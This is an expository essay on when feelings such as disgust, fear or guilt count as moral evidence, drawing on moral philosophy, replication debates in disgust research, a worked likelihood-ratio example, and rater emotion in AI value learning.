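# Which Emotional Inputs Count as Moral Evidence in AI Alignment, Law and Bioethics

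## What it means to treat a feeling as moral evidence

Moral evidence is anything that should raise or lower a person's confidence in a moral claim, such as the claim that a criminal sentence is too harsh or that a medical procedure is wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether feelings can be moral evidence. In *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, Kauppinen (2022) contrasts David Hume, who thought certain emotions were necessary to moral thought, with Immanuel Kant, who saw emotions as distortions or, at best, consequences of judgments that people reach without them. The disagreement matters in practice because emotional inputs (feelings, or reports, displays and traces of them) reach juries, hospital committees and the data used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and somebody has to decide how to treat them.

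Suppose a hospital ethics committee meets to consider the hospital's first transplant of a kidney from a genetically modified pig into a man whose own kidneys have failed. A nurse on the committee finds the idea disgusting. The patient, who has asked to speak, is afraid. The chaplain, also a member, is irritable because his car broke down on the way in, and the surgeon's slides annoy him.

The nurse's disgust might be a sign that something is wrong. She may have noticed, without yet being able to put it into words, that the surgeon talks about the patient as a test bed, so the committee would be foolish to ignore her. The patient's fear is a morally important fact in itself. He is suffering, and the committee owes him time, an honest account of the risks and someone to sit with him, even if the operation is as safe as the surgeon claims. Kurth (2022), in *Emotion*, describes visitors to a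 glass platform above the Grand Canyon who are terrified although they know it is safe. Their fear is real and unpleasant, but it is worthless as evidence about the platform. The chaplain's irritation is a source of error, because it has nothing to do with the operation and gives him no good reason to change his vote.

One feeling can play more than one of these roles. The patient may be afraid because nobody has told him what happens if the graft fails, in which case his fear is also a sign of a fault in how the hospital got his consent. The nurse's disgust may be mistaken. Kurth points out that people develop a lasting disgust at a food they ate shortly before falling ill, even when a stomach bug caused the illness, and that people have also felt disgust at interracial marriage. So the committee can't decide how to treat a feeling just from knowing that it is disgust or fear.

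### Whose feeling, and what caused it

How a feeling counts depends partly on whose it is. A decider's feeling is what the judge, committee member or data rater feels about the case. A party's feeling is what someone in the case feels, such as a victim's grief, a defendant's remorse or this patient's fear. The patient's fear counts even if it is inaccurate, because his welfare is part of what the committee is deciding about. The nurse's disgust counts only to the extent that it indicates something about the transplant, because ethics committees do not exist to spare their members discomfort.

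The distinction between the feelings of the people deciding and those of the people affected is a little blurred. If the patient's voice shakes, the committee members will feel pity, and his fear and their pity may deserve quite different treatment. Revulsion among the general public is harder to classify. A revolted citizen is partly a decider if public opinion makes the rules, and perhaps partly an affected party if living alongside the practice distresses her.

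A feeling's value as evidence also depends on its cause. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) uses the standard terms "integral" for an emotion that arises from the judgment or choice at hand and "incidental" for one that carries over from another situation. The nurse's disgust at the transplant is integral, and the chaplain's temper is incidental. Parties have incidental feelings too, and these still matter as facts about the person even though they are not evidence about the choice. If the patient is frightened mainly because his sister had a heart attack last week, his fear gives the committee no evidence about pig kidneys, but he is still suffering and needs someone to sit with him.

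Integral feelings can help or mislead people, and Lerner and colleagues review evidence of both. People with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that integrates emotion with thought, keep picking a risky financial option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understand that it is the worse choice. They seem to lack the bodily alarm that gives other people a reasonable fear of high risks. However, someone who is afraid of flying may drive instead, which is far more likely to kill him over the same distance. His fear is integral, since it is about the flight, but it misleads him badly. Showing that a feeling is integral therefore removes one reason for dismissing it, but doesn't show that the feeling is correct.

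### Affect as information

People cannot always tell which of their feelings are incidental, so the chaplain may not realize that he should set his foul mood aside. The psychological theory of affect-as-information ("affect" is psychologists' general word for feeling) explains why. According to *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010), people forming a judgment in effect ask themselves how they feel about the thing in front of them, and take their current feeling as the answer. But they are more sensitive to their feelings than to where those feelings come from. The chaplain therefore finds the slides irritating without noticing that his irritation is left over from the car.

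Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, describe their founding experiment from 1983. They put participants in a small, dark, soundproofed room and asked them to describe a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. They told some participants that earlier students had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that students had felt elated there, and told a control group nothing. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with their lives. A sad mood lowered the ratings, but much less among people who could blame the room, and more among people who felt sad in a room that was supposed to cheer them up. The explanations made a difference only for sad moods. Still, people were treating a feeling as evidence, giving it less weight when they had another explanation for it.

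In a second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students called on rainy days reported less satisfaction than those called on sunny days, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather. This result is more famous than the first but less reliable. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations in which weather had almost no effect, and an American sample of a million people that also showed none. The original effect, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was also suspiciously large, since the gap between the recently married and the recently widowed is about 1.5. Simonsohn adds that none of this makes the underlying theory wrong. However, other attempts to repeat the mood experiments with larger samples have mostly found small effects or nothing significant. Kauppinen reports something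 similar for moral judgment. Some researchers found that disgusting surroundings changed people's moral verdicts, but the results have not replicated well and may disappear after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking findings. The theory still seems a reasonable account of how an incidental feeling could influence a judgment, but it is much less certain how often that happens and how much it shifts a moral verdict.

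Schwarz and Clore distinguish emotions, which are about something in particular, from moods, which usually are not. At eight o'clock, standing beside his car, the chaplain knows exactly what he is angry about. By ten the anger has faded into a general irritability with no obvious source, and Schwarz and Clore suggest that the feeling is now most likely to affect his view of something else.

### Two accounts of moral judgment

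Affect-as-information is a theory of judgment in general. Two accounts specific to moral judgment often come up in arguments about emotional evidence, and they have different consequences for the committee.

The first is the social intuitionist model, from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In this model, a quick intuition, often an emotional one, causes the moral judgment, and reasoning usually comes afterwards, mostly to persuade other people. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, on vacation from college, who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Most people who hear it immediately say the act was wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try other reasons, and finally say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. In an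 earlier study of offensive but harmless acts, Haidt and two colleagues found that how much an act would bother people predicted their condemnation of it better than their beliefs about its harmfulness did.

If Haidt is right about the committee, the nurse could write a careful memorandum against the transplant that never mentions disgust, even if disgust were the whole cause of her view. Banning feelings from the minutes would therefore not stop them from influencing the vote. But this would not show that her feeling deserved any credit. Haidt is explicit that his model describes how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions often produces poor or even disastrous results in public health, public policy and the law of civil damages. The model also has serious critics. Kauppinen describes a rival school which holds that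 people first unconsciously analyse an act, for example whether it caused harm and whether someone intended that harm, and then apply moral principles to the result. On this view, the emotion may be an effect of the judgment rather than its cause.

The second account is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), Greene attributes characteristically deontological judgments (roughly, that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the most good) to automatic emotional responses, and characteristically utilitarian ones (that one should do whatever brings about the most good) to controlled thinking. The standard test is a pair of stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but most would not push a large man off a footbridge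 to stop it, though both acts would kill one person to save five. Greene thinks this is because the thought of hands-on violence triggers an automatic negative emotional response. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), he compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is slower but can handle anything. He thinks good judgment needs both, but that unfamiliar problems call for more of the manual mode.

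That advice would count against the nurse, since pig kidneys are a very unfamiliar problem. But it relies on a theory that some evidence has weakened. Guy Kahane and colleagues, whose work Kauppinen summarises, found that slow, controlled thinking is associated with counterintuitive verdicts of either kind. For example, the very few people who agree with Kant that one must not lie even to a murderer looking for his victim also reach their answer slowly. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, now accepts that trolley-style dilemmas do not pit a fast process against a slow one, and says the theory "needs revision". He maintains that there is still strong evidence, above all from patients with brain injuries, for distinct emotional and rational responses that conflict.

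### What there is to decide

The committee has to decide separately for each emotional input whether to admit it as evidence, on which question, and with what weight, because "Should we listen to feelings?" is too broad a question to answer.

The committee should disregard the chaplain's irritation, which should be easy if he or anyone else notices it. The main difficulty with the patient's fear is deciding which question it bears on. It plainly bears on whether he is ready to consent and on how the staff should look after him, but much less on whether transplants from pigs are permissible in general. A committee that carried it over from his case to the general question would be making a mistake, even though the fear was real and relevant to his case. The nurse's disgust might be a good reason to ask what the committee has overlooked, but a poor reason to vote no. Psychologists have found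 that what people conclude from a feeling depends on the question they are answering, even in more ordinary settings. Schwarz describes experiments in which people who feel happy while reading a sad story conclude that it is not a good sad story.

It is hard to judge how much weight a feeling deserves. Schwarz notes that when people suspect a feeling has biased them and have little else to go on, they usually overcorrect and end up biased in the opposite direction. A chaplain who realises that he has been unfair to the surgeon might approve a plan he should have questioned more closely.

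Courts cannot leave each juror to decide which feelings count as evidence, because a verdict should not depend on the jury's mood or on whether the defendant is likeable. In studies that Lerner and colleagues review, anger from an unrelated source made people more inclined to hold individuals responsible for outcomes, while sadness from an unrelated source made them more inclined to attribute outcomes to fate or circumstances. Such feelings could affect verdicts, since juries decide whether a defendant is responsible. Yet a court that excluded all emotion would lose facts it needs, such as how badly a crime has hurt the victim.

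In bioethics, new techniques often provoke revulsion before anyone has worked out an argument against them, and bioethicists have to respond to the people who feel it. Some defend the argument from repugnance, which treats widespread disgust at a practice as evidence that it is wrong. Others draw on Greene, who argues that research on moral judgment should lower our confidence in some intuitive verdicts and in the ethical theories that rest on them. Blumenthal-Barby relays his argument to bioethicists in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*.

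AI developers face the same problem in value learning, where an AI system infers what people value from their judgments, choices or reactions instead of being given those values as rules. In one common method, raters compare pairs of the system's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers to guide the system's training. Whatever the raters felt as they chose can therefore become part of the system's standards. A rater may mark an answer down because it is cruel, because it touches on something she finds disgusting, or because she slept badly, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. The committee can ask the chaplain what is bothering him, but a developer who has only the recorded choices cannot ask the rater, and the resulting standards will apply to many people besides the raters.

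## How a feeling could carry information about right and wrong

A sounding smoke alarm is evidence of fire because fires make smoke and smoke sets off the alarm. Anyone who wants to treat the nurse's disgust, or a data rater's, as moral evidence needs a similar explanation of why wrong acts would trigger the feeling more often than harmless ones do. Philosophers have offered several explanations, and they disagree about which feelings to trust and when.

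### Emotions as perceptions of value

The simplest account is that feeling is a kind of perception. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues that fear presents a charging dog as fearsome much as sight presents a poppy as blue. She points to several similarities. Nobody can decide to feel fear, just as nobody can decide to see white snow as orange. Both kinds of experience are usually caused by things in the world, and both can be mistaken. Both can also persist despite contrary beliefs. Someone who knows that the two lines in an optical illusion are equally long still sees one as longer, and someone who knows that a tiger is behind solid bars may still be terrified. Feelings also come in degrees, which can match how fearsome, for example, a thing is. Intense fear suits a furious bull better than a mildly irritated cow.

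If Tappolet is right, a person whose feeling arises in favourable circumstances, with nothing interfering, already has some justification for the matching value judgment. This justification is prima facie, meaning it holds until something defeats it. One would then expect feelings to be right by default and their mistakes to have identifiable causes, such as the chaplain's car.

*Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?* (Hayenhjelm, 2020) examines a stronger claim, which the philosopher Sabine Roeser makes in her work on technological risk. Roeser calls moral emotions "felt value judgments". Tappolet thinks a young child can be afraid without the concept of the fearsome, but Roeser thinks a moral emotion normally includes a moral belief, which can amount to knowledge if it is true and justified. She also thinks nobody can have moral knowledge without such emotions. Her main evidence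 comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could no longer feel emotions after brain damage. They kept their intelligence and general knowledge but could no longer make sensible moral decisions in concrete situations.

Hayenhjelm replies that these patients had clearly lost a practical skill, but that it is less clear what their cases show about moral truths that could be written down. Also, even if people need emotions in general to reason well, it doesn't follow that the disgust this nurse feels this morning will improve this vote.

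Hayenhjelm also doubts that the comparison with sight extends far beyond simple scenes. When somebody leaves a baby in the baking sun, a passer-by can see nearly everything that matters. Decisions about risk are rarely like that, because the person deciding may see only part of a complicated situation. The nurse, for example, can see how the surgeon talks to his patient but not how often such grafts fail.

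The philosopher Michael Brady objects that people treat emotion and sight differently. Mitchell's *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* gives the example of someone looking at an oak in a park. It would be odd to ask him why he sees it as a tree, unless the question was about neurophysiology. But according to Brady, it always makes sense to ask someone why he is afraid of a dog, and a good answer will mention something about the dog. So the fear needs reasons in a way that seeing the oak does not.

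Mitchell answers with the example of a funeral, where nobody asks the bereaved why they are sad about the death because everyone can already see that the sadness makes sense. This is enough to show that emotions don't always invite the question of why someone feels them. However, Mitchell accepts that most emotions do, and disgust at an unfamiliar medical procedure surely invites the question more than grief at a funeral does.

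Brady thinks feelings can still be useful. Monteleone, in a review of Brady's *Emotional Insight* (2013), explains that for Brady an emotion captures and holds a person's attention, which prompts him to look for features that would justify the emotion. A man terrified of a lion notices its claws and teeth. Until he does, his fear can stand in for a reason to think the lion dangerous. Afterwards the fear adds nothing, because the claws and teeth are the real reasons.

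This seems the right way to treat the nurse's disgust. It is a good reason to reread the consent form, but if the form turns out to be misleading, the committee should object to the form and not count her disgust as a second objection. But Monteleone points out that, to shift the blame, a dangerous driver may get angry at the person who honks at him, and that an angry person is more likely to find evidence of wrongdoing than a calm one. So somebody who is not disgusted should read the consent form too.

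### Disgust, contagion and rules of thumb

Disgust is a harder case than fear, because it probably began as a defence against bad food. Fischer's *Disgust as Heuristic* sets out the theory that it helped our omnivorous ancestors avoid swallowing poisons and pathogens. People also feel disgust at things that have touched something disgusting. Most people find a stick disgusting if they know it has been sitting in feces, even if it looks clean.

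Seeing some kinds of bad conduct makes people more likely to do the same. In *The Good and the Gross* (2013), Alexandra Plakias suggested that moral disgust picks out conduct of this kind. If so, people should feel disgust at the misbehaviour that others are most likely to copy.

Fischer points out that the wrongs people copy are mostly not the ones that disgust them. People readily copy each other in hiding tips from the tax office, taking office supplies home and passing on gossip they promised to keep secret, but these things rarely disgust anybody. News reports about bestiality, on the other hand, do not promote bestiality. A defender of the theory that disgust tracks wrongs that spread could answer that bestiality would spread if people weren't disgusted by it. But this is hard to test, and it looks doubtful for the worst cases. Fischer discusses a German man who killed and ate a willing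 volunteer, a practice that would be unlikely to catch on however people felt about it. Contagion also doesn't explain why such acts are so wrong. People condemn a brutal rape and murder because of what the killer did to the victim, and they would condemn it just as strongly if nobody were tempted to imitate him.

Plakias later developed the idea, arguing that disgust is a response to wrongness that works as a signal and stops other people from imitating the violation. That may be a better account of what disgust is for, but it makes the feeling less useful as evidence to the person who has it. If the nurse is disgusted because she already thinks the transplant is wrong, she can't cite her disgust as a further reason for thinking so.

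Fischer proposes that disgust triggers a heuristic, a mental shortcut that works well enough in ordinary conditions. The rule is "If x is disgusting, and we wouldn't do x, then x is morally wrong." The "we" matters because someone may find cleaning toilets disgusting and never do it, yet not conclude that it is immoral, since other members of his community do it regularly. On this account, disgust indicates that somebody has broken a norm by which a community defines itself. Whether it is a good guide to wrongness depends on whether there are good reasons for the norm. Fischer therefore trusts disgust more in a pluralistic democracy reacting to torture than in a conservative religious group reacting to certain sexual practices.

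Fischer imagines a man called Steve, who finds gay sex disgusting and believes it is wrong. Steve discovers that neither he nor anyone in his community has a good argument for this belief, and he gives it up. The same thing happens with open relationships, some kinds of pornography and other sexual practices. By the time he hears about people who have sex dressed as animals, his disgust has misled him about sex so often that he shouldn't trust it. But Steve is also disgusted by dog fighting and by standard practices on factory farms, and he easily finds independent reasons to support those reactions. Fischer thinks that when Steve is then disgusted by slaughter on the best family farms, he may go on trusting the feeling for a while, even though he can't say why it is wrong.

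The idea that a feeling has a separate track record in each domain is useful, and it doesn't require knowing what disgust evolved to detect. But it implies, as Fischer accepts, that before Steve started checking, his disgust justified him in condemning gay sex. Many readers will think justification should require more than that. The rule is also hard to apply to anything really new. The hospital committee can't say whether "we" transplant pig kidneys, because that is what it is meeting to decide.

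### Value that depends on sentiment

In the accounts so far, wrongness is separate from feeling, as a fire is separate from the alarm. David Hume thought the two were more closely connected. In his view, the final verdict on people's characters and actions depends on "some internal sense or feeling" common to the whole species. In *No Need to Get Emotional?*, András Szigeti calls the general claim that values depend on emotions the Dependence Thesis.

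The crudest version of the claim is that an act is wrong simply because people disapprove of it. On that view, the people who felt disgust at interracial marriage could not have been mistaken so long as enough others agreed. Neo-sentimentalists avoid this result. Mitchell explains that, on their view, calling a dog dangerous is partly saying that fear of it is appropriate, whether or not anybody feels it. Similarly, calling an act wrong might be saying that guilt or anger about it is appropriate. Szigeti describes philosophers in this tradition who accept that particular feelings can mislead but think people must ultimately settle disputes about value by consulting their feelings.

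Brady uses the neo-sentimentalist view to make a second objection to emotional evidence. If "dangerous" partly means "fear is appropriate", then someone who cites his fear as evidence of danger is citing it as evidence of its own appropriateness, which looks circular. It would be circular if he had only the fear to go on. But if he knows that his fears about dogs have usually been appropriate, then that record and his new fear together are some evidence that this dog is dangerous.

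Szigeti's objection is more damaging. He thinks emotions are heuristics that replace a difficult question ("Did I do wrong?") with an easier one ("Do I feel guilty?"). This usually works in the simple, familiar situations that guilt seems best suited to, where one person visibly harms another. But people who contribute to a large collective harm, such as pollution, tend to feel little or no guilt, and they feel even less as the number of contributors grows and the harm becomes slower, more distant and more widely spread. Philosophers from opposing schools agree that such contributions are often culpable and don't become less so in the same way.

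A sentimentalist can reply that guilt would still be appropriate for the polluters, even though none of them feels it. But she can hardly have learned this from a feeling that nobody had, so she seems to have worked it out by reflection. Szigeti concludes that feelings give people a reasonable first opinion about value but should not be the final authority on it.

### Values as concepts that carry feeling

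A similar idea has a more practical purpose in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) wanted to specify what a value-learning system should look for. He thought the usual answer, people's preferences, was inadequate, because a preference in the economist's sense only records which option somebody picks. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the tray they did not point at. Many pointed at the five. A system that went by their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

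Sotala's alternative starts from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Because evolution could not prepare humans for every situation, they evolved experiences that work as rewards and punishments, such as the pleasure of eating or the pain of an injury. A learner also needs a value function, an estimate of how much future reward it can expect from its present situation. Since situations rarely repeat exactly, it helps to group those with similar prospects, and Sotala thinks this is part of what concepts do. He cites an Atari-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Its internal representations of two Space Invaders screens could be close together even if the screens looked quite different, provided they were about equally promising.

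People's concepts tend to come with affect, a pleasant or unpleasant tone, and Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function this way. Affect changes with a creature's needs, as a value function should. For example, rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes but come to like them when they are short of salt. Affect also spreads backwards from an outcome to whatever leads up to it, so a person attacked on a certain street may later feel afraid just thinking of walking there. Sotala defines human values as "mental representations which encode the brain's value function" by carrying affect.

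A system built on this idea would work out what a person finds rewarding, map her concepts and the feelings attached to each, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For a situation she had never experienced, it would estimate how rewarding she would find it. It would also check its own plans against the map, so it would not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please unless she would approve of that under her present values.

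Such a system would learn what people value, which may not be what is right. If a man's concept of interracial marriage carries strong disgust, then opposition to it is one of his values on Sotala's definition, and a system that recorded it would be describing his values accurately. Sotala draws on Haidt's suggestion that people absorb many moral intuitions from their culture and peers, perhaps especially between the ages of nine and fifteen. If so, a system that learns values from affect would also learn the disgust a person picked up from schoolmates.

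Affect's sensitivity to context also makes it harder to use as evidence of someone's values. Sotala notes that a person out alone at night may suddenly find a familiar route threatening, and he takes this as a sign that affect behaves like a value function. But a system relying on affect alone couldn't tell whether the feelings at night or the ones at noon show what the person values.

Sotala acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. People can want things they don't like, as in a compulsion, and he focuses on liking only because it seems closer to what matters to them. The framework made no new testable predictions, and it left out dual-process theories such as Greene's. It is probably best read as a hypothesis about where to look for human values, which leaves open which of those values deserve to be followed.

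### How far a feeling should move a belief

None of these authors puts a number on how much a feeling should change anyone's mind. Probability theory offers a simple measure, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the feeling if the act is wrong, divided by its probability if the act is not wrong. Multiplying the initial odds that the act is wrong by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 unfamiliar practices, of which 300 are wrong and 700 are harmless, so the probability that a given practice is wrong starts at 0.30. People feel disgust at 80% of the wrong practices (240) and 60% of the harmless ones (420). Of the 660 practices that disgust people, 240 are wrong, so disgust raises the probability only to about 0.36. Now suppose that people who take part feel guilt at 60% of the wrong practices (180) and 10% of the harmless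 ones (70). Of these 250 practices, 180 are wrong, so guilt raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.72. Irritation about a broken-down car is equally common in both groups, so it leaves the probability at 0.30.

| Feeling (invented figures) | How often at wrong practices | How often at harmless ones | Likelihood ratio | Probability of wrong if felt | Probability of wrong if not felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
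| Disgust | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Guilt | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Incidental irritation | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In this example, disgust accompanies more of the wrong practices than guilt does, but it is much weaker evidence of wrongness because it also accompanies so many harmless ones. People who defend disgust by listing atrocities that revolt everyone, or attack it by listing old bigotries, are considering only one of the two rates in the ratio. Disgust alone would make a practice more likely to be wrong than not only if the ratio exceeded about 2.3 in this example. If people feel disgust at 80% of wrong practices, they would have to feel it at fewer than about 34% of harmless ones.

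The last column shows that a missing feeling can be evidence too. With these figures, the absence of disgust shifts the probability more than its presence does. But a missing feeling is useful evidence only when people would probably have had the feeling if the act were wrong. If only 6% of those who contribute to a harmful kind of pollution feel guilty, and 5% of those who contribute to a harmless kind do, then a polluter's lack of guilt leaves the probability at about 0.30.

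The ratio also depends on what one already knows, which is Brady's point about the lion put in terms of probability. If the committee has already considered the surgeon's remarks about his patient, and the nurse's disgust is only a reaction to those remarks, then her disgust has a ratio of 1 and the committee should not count it as further evidence.

### A thousand disgusted people

Weak evidence becomes strong when enough people supply it independently. If ten people each felt disgust for separate reasons, with the same invented ratio of 1.33, the probability would rise from 0.30 to about 0.88. With a thousand people, it would be almost 1.

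But suppose that a thousand people acquired the same disposition from the community they grew up in, so that they all feel disgust together, at 80% of wrong practices and 60% of harmless ones. Their shared disgust is 1.33 times as likely if a practice is wrong as if it is harmless, which is the same ratio as for one person. The probability that the practice is wrong therefore still rises only to 0.36.

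Unanimity can even be a warning sign. If the thousand people's reactions were independent, about 800 of them would feel disgust at a wrong practice and about 600 at a harmless one. Unanimous disgust would be extremely unlikely in either case, so it suggests that their feelings come from the same source.

Real groups fall somewhere in between, since neighbours share an upbringing but have had different experiences and noticed different things. Ten communities whose dispositions formed separately might count as nearly ten witnesses. They would count as fewer if all ten had inherited the same tendency from their evolutionary past. This is one reason evolutionary debunking arguments, which trace moral responses to selection for fitness rather than truth, threaten so many feelings at once. The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent processes led from the practice to the feeling,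 and a survey that only counts disgusted people can't measure that.

### The missing answer key

The model's main limit is that nobody can look up the real ratios. A doctor can find out how reliable a pregnancy test is by waiting to see who has a baby. Testing disgust the same way would require a list of wrong and harmless practices that everyone accepted and that was drawn up without the help of disgust, and no such list exists. Steve checks his feelings against arguments, but his confidence in the arguments may depend partly on other feelings, such as compassion for the dogs.

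The philosophers also disagree about whether there could be such a list. Milona, in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, observes that Brady's and Szigeti's objections both imply that people have some way of learning about value other than emotion. If they do, they can in principle use it to check their feelings. Milona offers a qualified defence of the opposite view, that moral knowledge rests on emotion as knowledge of the physical world rests on perception. On that view, people could only check some feelings against others, much as they check one glance with a second look or by touch. Roeser similarly recommends using compassion and reason to correct other emotions.

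As a more modest check, the committee could count how often disgust accompanies clear cases of right and wrong. Its members presumably agree, for example, that torture is wrong and that lending a neighbour a ladder is not. But they don't need disgust to judge such cases, and the rates might not hold for pig kidneys, where unfamiliarity could be producing much of the feeling.

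## Tests for when a feeling should be discounted

Nobody can look up how often disgust or anger is right, so people who want to screen feelings have to look for signs that a particular feeling is unreliable. They can ask what set it off, how people came to have such feelings, what state the person was in, whether the feeling responds to morally irrelevant things, and whether the person can give reasons for it. A bad answer is at most what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is information that a belief or feeling came from a source that doesn't track the truth. It doesn't show that the practice the feeling condemns is harmless, just as someone who learns that his thermometer is broken loses his evidence of a fever but doesn't learn that he is well.

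### Unrelated causes

The simplest rule is to discard a feeling if something unrelated to the case caused it. This rule excludes the chaplain's irritation but keeps the nurse's disgust if the way the surgeon talked about his patient caused it.

Hardly anyone disputes this rule in principle. How much it matters in practice depends on how often incidental feelings change moral verdicts, which psychologists have studied mainly with disgust. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) explains that experimenters use disgust because they can hope to induce it without adding a moral opinion. Anger usually involves a belief that somebody has done wrong, but rotting food disgusts people without any such belief.

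In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized 64 highly hypnotizable people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. The participants then rated the wrongness of six misdeeds from 0 to 100. Each person read three stories that contained their trigger word and three that didn't. For example, a congressman "will take bribes" in one version of a story and "is often bribed" in the other. Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating was 73.9 with the trigger word and 64.7 without it. The experimenters also invited everyone to "take" a cookie, and those whose trigger word was "take" took fewer than half as many as the others.

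In a second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, the gap between the average ratings was smaller (73.4 against 69.6) and statistically significant on only one of two tests. Wheatley and Haidt also added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The trigger word raised the average wrongness rating of his conduct from 2.7 to 14.0 out of 100. Stich (2011), in *We're All Connected*, says many participants insisted that Dan was doing something wrong. Some did, but such a low average suggests that most saw little or nothing to condemn.

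Three years later, *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), by the psychologist Simone Schnall and three colleagues, tested four other sources of disgust: a bad smell, a filthy room, a disgusting memory and a film clip. Stich describes the room as having greasy pizza boxes in the trash, a sticky chair and a chewed pen for filling in the answers. Disgusted people gave harsher judgments in all four experiments, but in three of them only people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations showed the effect. In a pilot study, participants who put their arms into a gooey substance judged no more harshly than anyone else. Schnall's team suggested that these participants discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. That explanation fits the affect-as-information theory, but it would also be easy to offer for any experiment that failed.

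### How much induced disgust matters

Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments of this kind, 31 published and 19 unpublished. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and only 0.03 in the unpublished ones. Small published studies also reported suspiciously large effects, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Landy and Goodwin applied a standard correction that estimates how many studies are missing and fills in their likely results. It added ten studies and lowered the average to −0.01.

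"Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?" treats even its estimate of d = 0.11 as an upper limit on how much unrelated disgust makes moral judgments harsher, because many of the experiments may have prompted moral disapproval as well as disgust. Someone sitting at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. The usual film clip shows a drug addict groping in a public toilet for his drugs, and viewers may disapprove of him before they reach the questionnaire.

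Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have larger effects than disgusting pictures. In a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine and two colleagues, 57 people drank water, fruit punch or a bitter herbal tonic. The tonic made their judgments harsher by more than a standard deviation, one of the largest effects reported. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 repetitions of that experiment, with 1,137 participants in total. The effects were much smaller, some went in the opposite direction, and all were statistically compatible with zero. In one further analysis, people who drank the tonic judged more harshly than those who drank water, but not more harshly than those who drank punch. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports no direct effect in two samples totalling 1,412 people. It also reports no sign that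 people who are more sensitive to their bodies react differently, which weakens the main qualification in Schnall's results.

Some researchers still defend the effect. Schnall's laboratory maintains on its University of Cambridge page, *Emotions and Morality*, that others have replicated and extended her finding. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* defends her related experiment, in which people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film made more lenient judgments. In the failed replication, 41% of the answers were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original, which left less room for a difference to appear.

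New positive results keep appearing, but they are inconsistent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 students in Guangzhou judge the same misdeeds on three occasions, beside an open bottle that smelled of strawberries, fish or nothing. The students judged harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one, but their views of impure acts, such as drinking urine, didn't change. Some earlier experiments had found the reverse, and Landy and Goodwin found no difference between the two kinds of wrong. When small studies disagree about where an effect appears, chance is a fairly good explanation for all of them. It is also unclear whether disgust affects moral judgment differently from other kinds of discomfort. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*,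 had people judge offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust*, the philosopher Joshua May (2018) argues that incidental disgust at best makes people slightly harsher about things they already condemn. In the hypnosis experiment, disgust raised the wrongness rating of the congressman's bribe from about 79 to about 91, but people already thought the bribe was wrong. May compares disgust to tiredness, which might also make jurors a little harsher but wouldn't be a lawyer's strategy for winning a case.

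May also thinks disgust usually follows a moral judgment instead of producing it. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health, and there is some evidence that Americans became more disgusted by cigarettes after they came to disapprove of smoking. He admits that the direct evidence about timing comes from two brain-wave studies in a single laboratory. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* reports a more recent experiment that also supports his view. People read about someone going to a crowded festival while sick. Descriptions that made this sound harmful led them to see it as a much more serious moral matter, but descriptions that made it sound disgusting had no significant effect.

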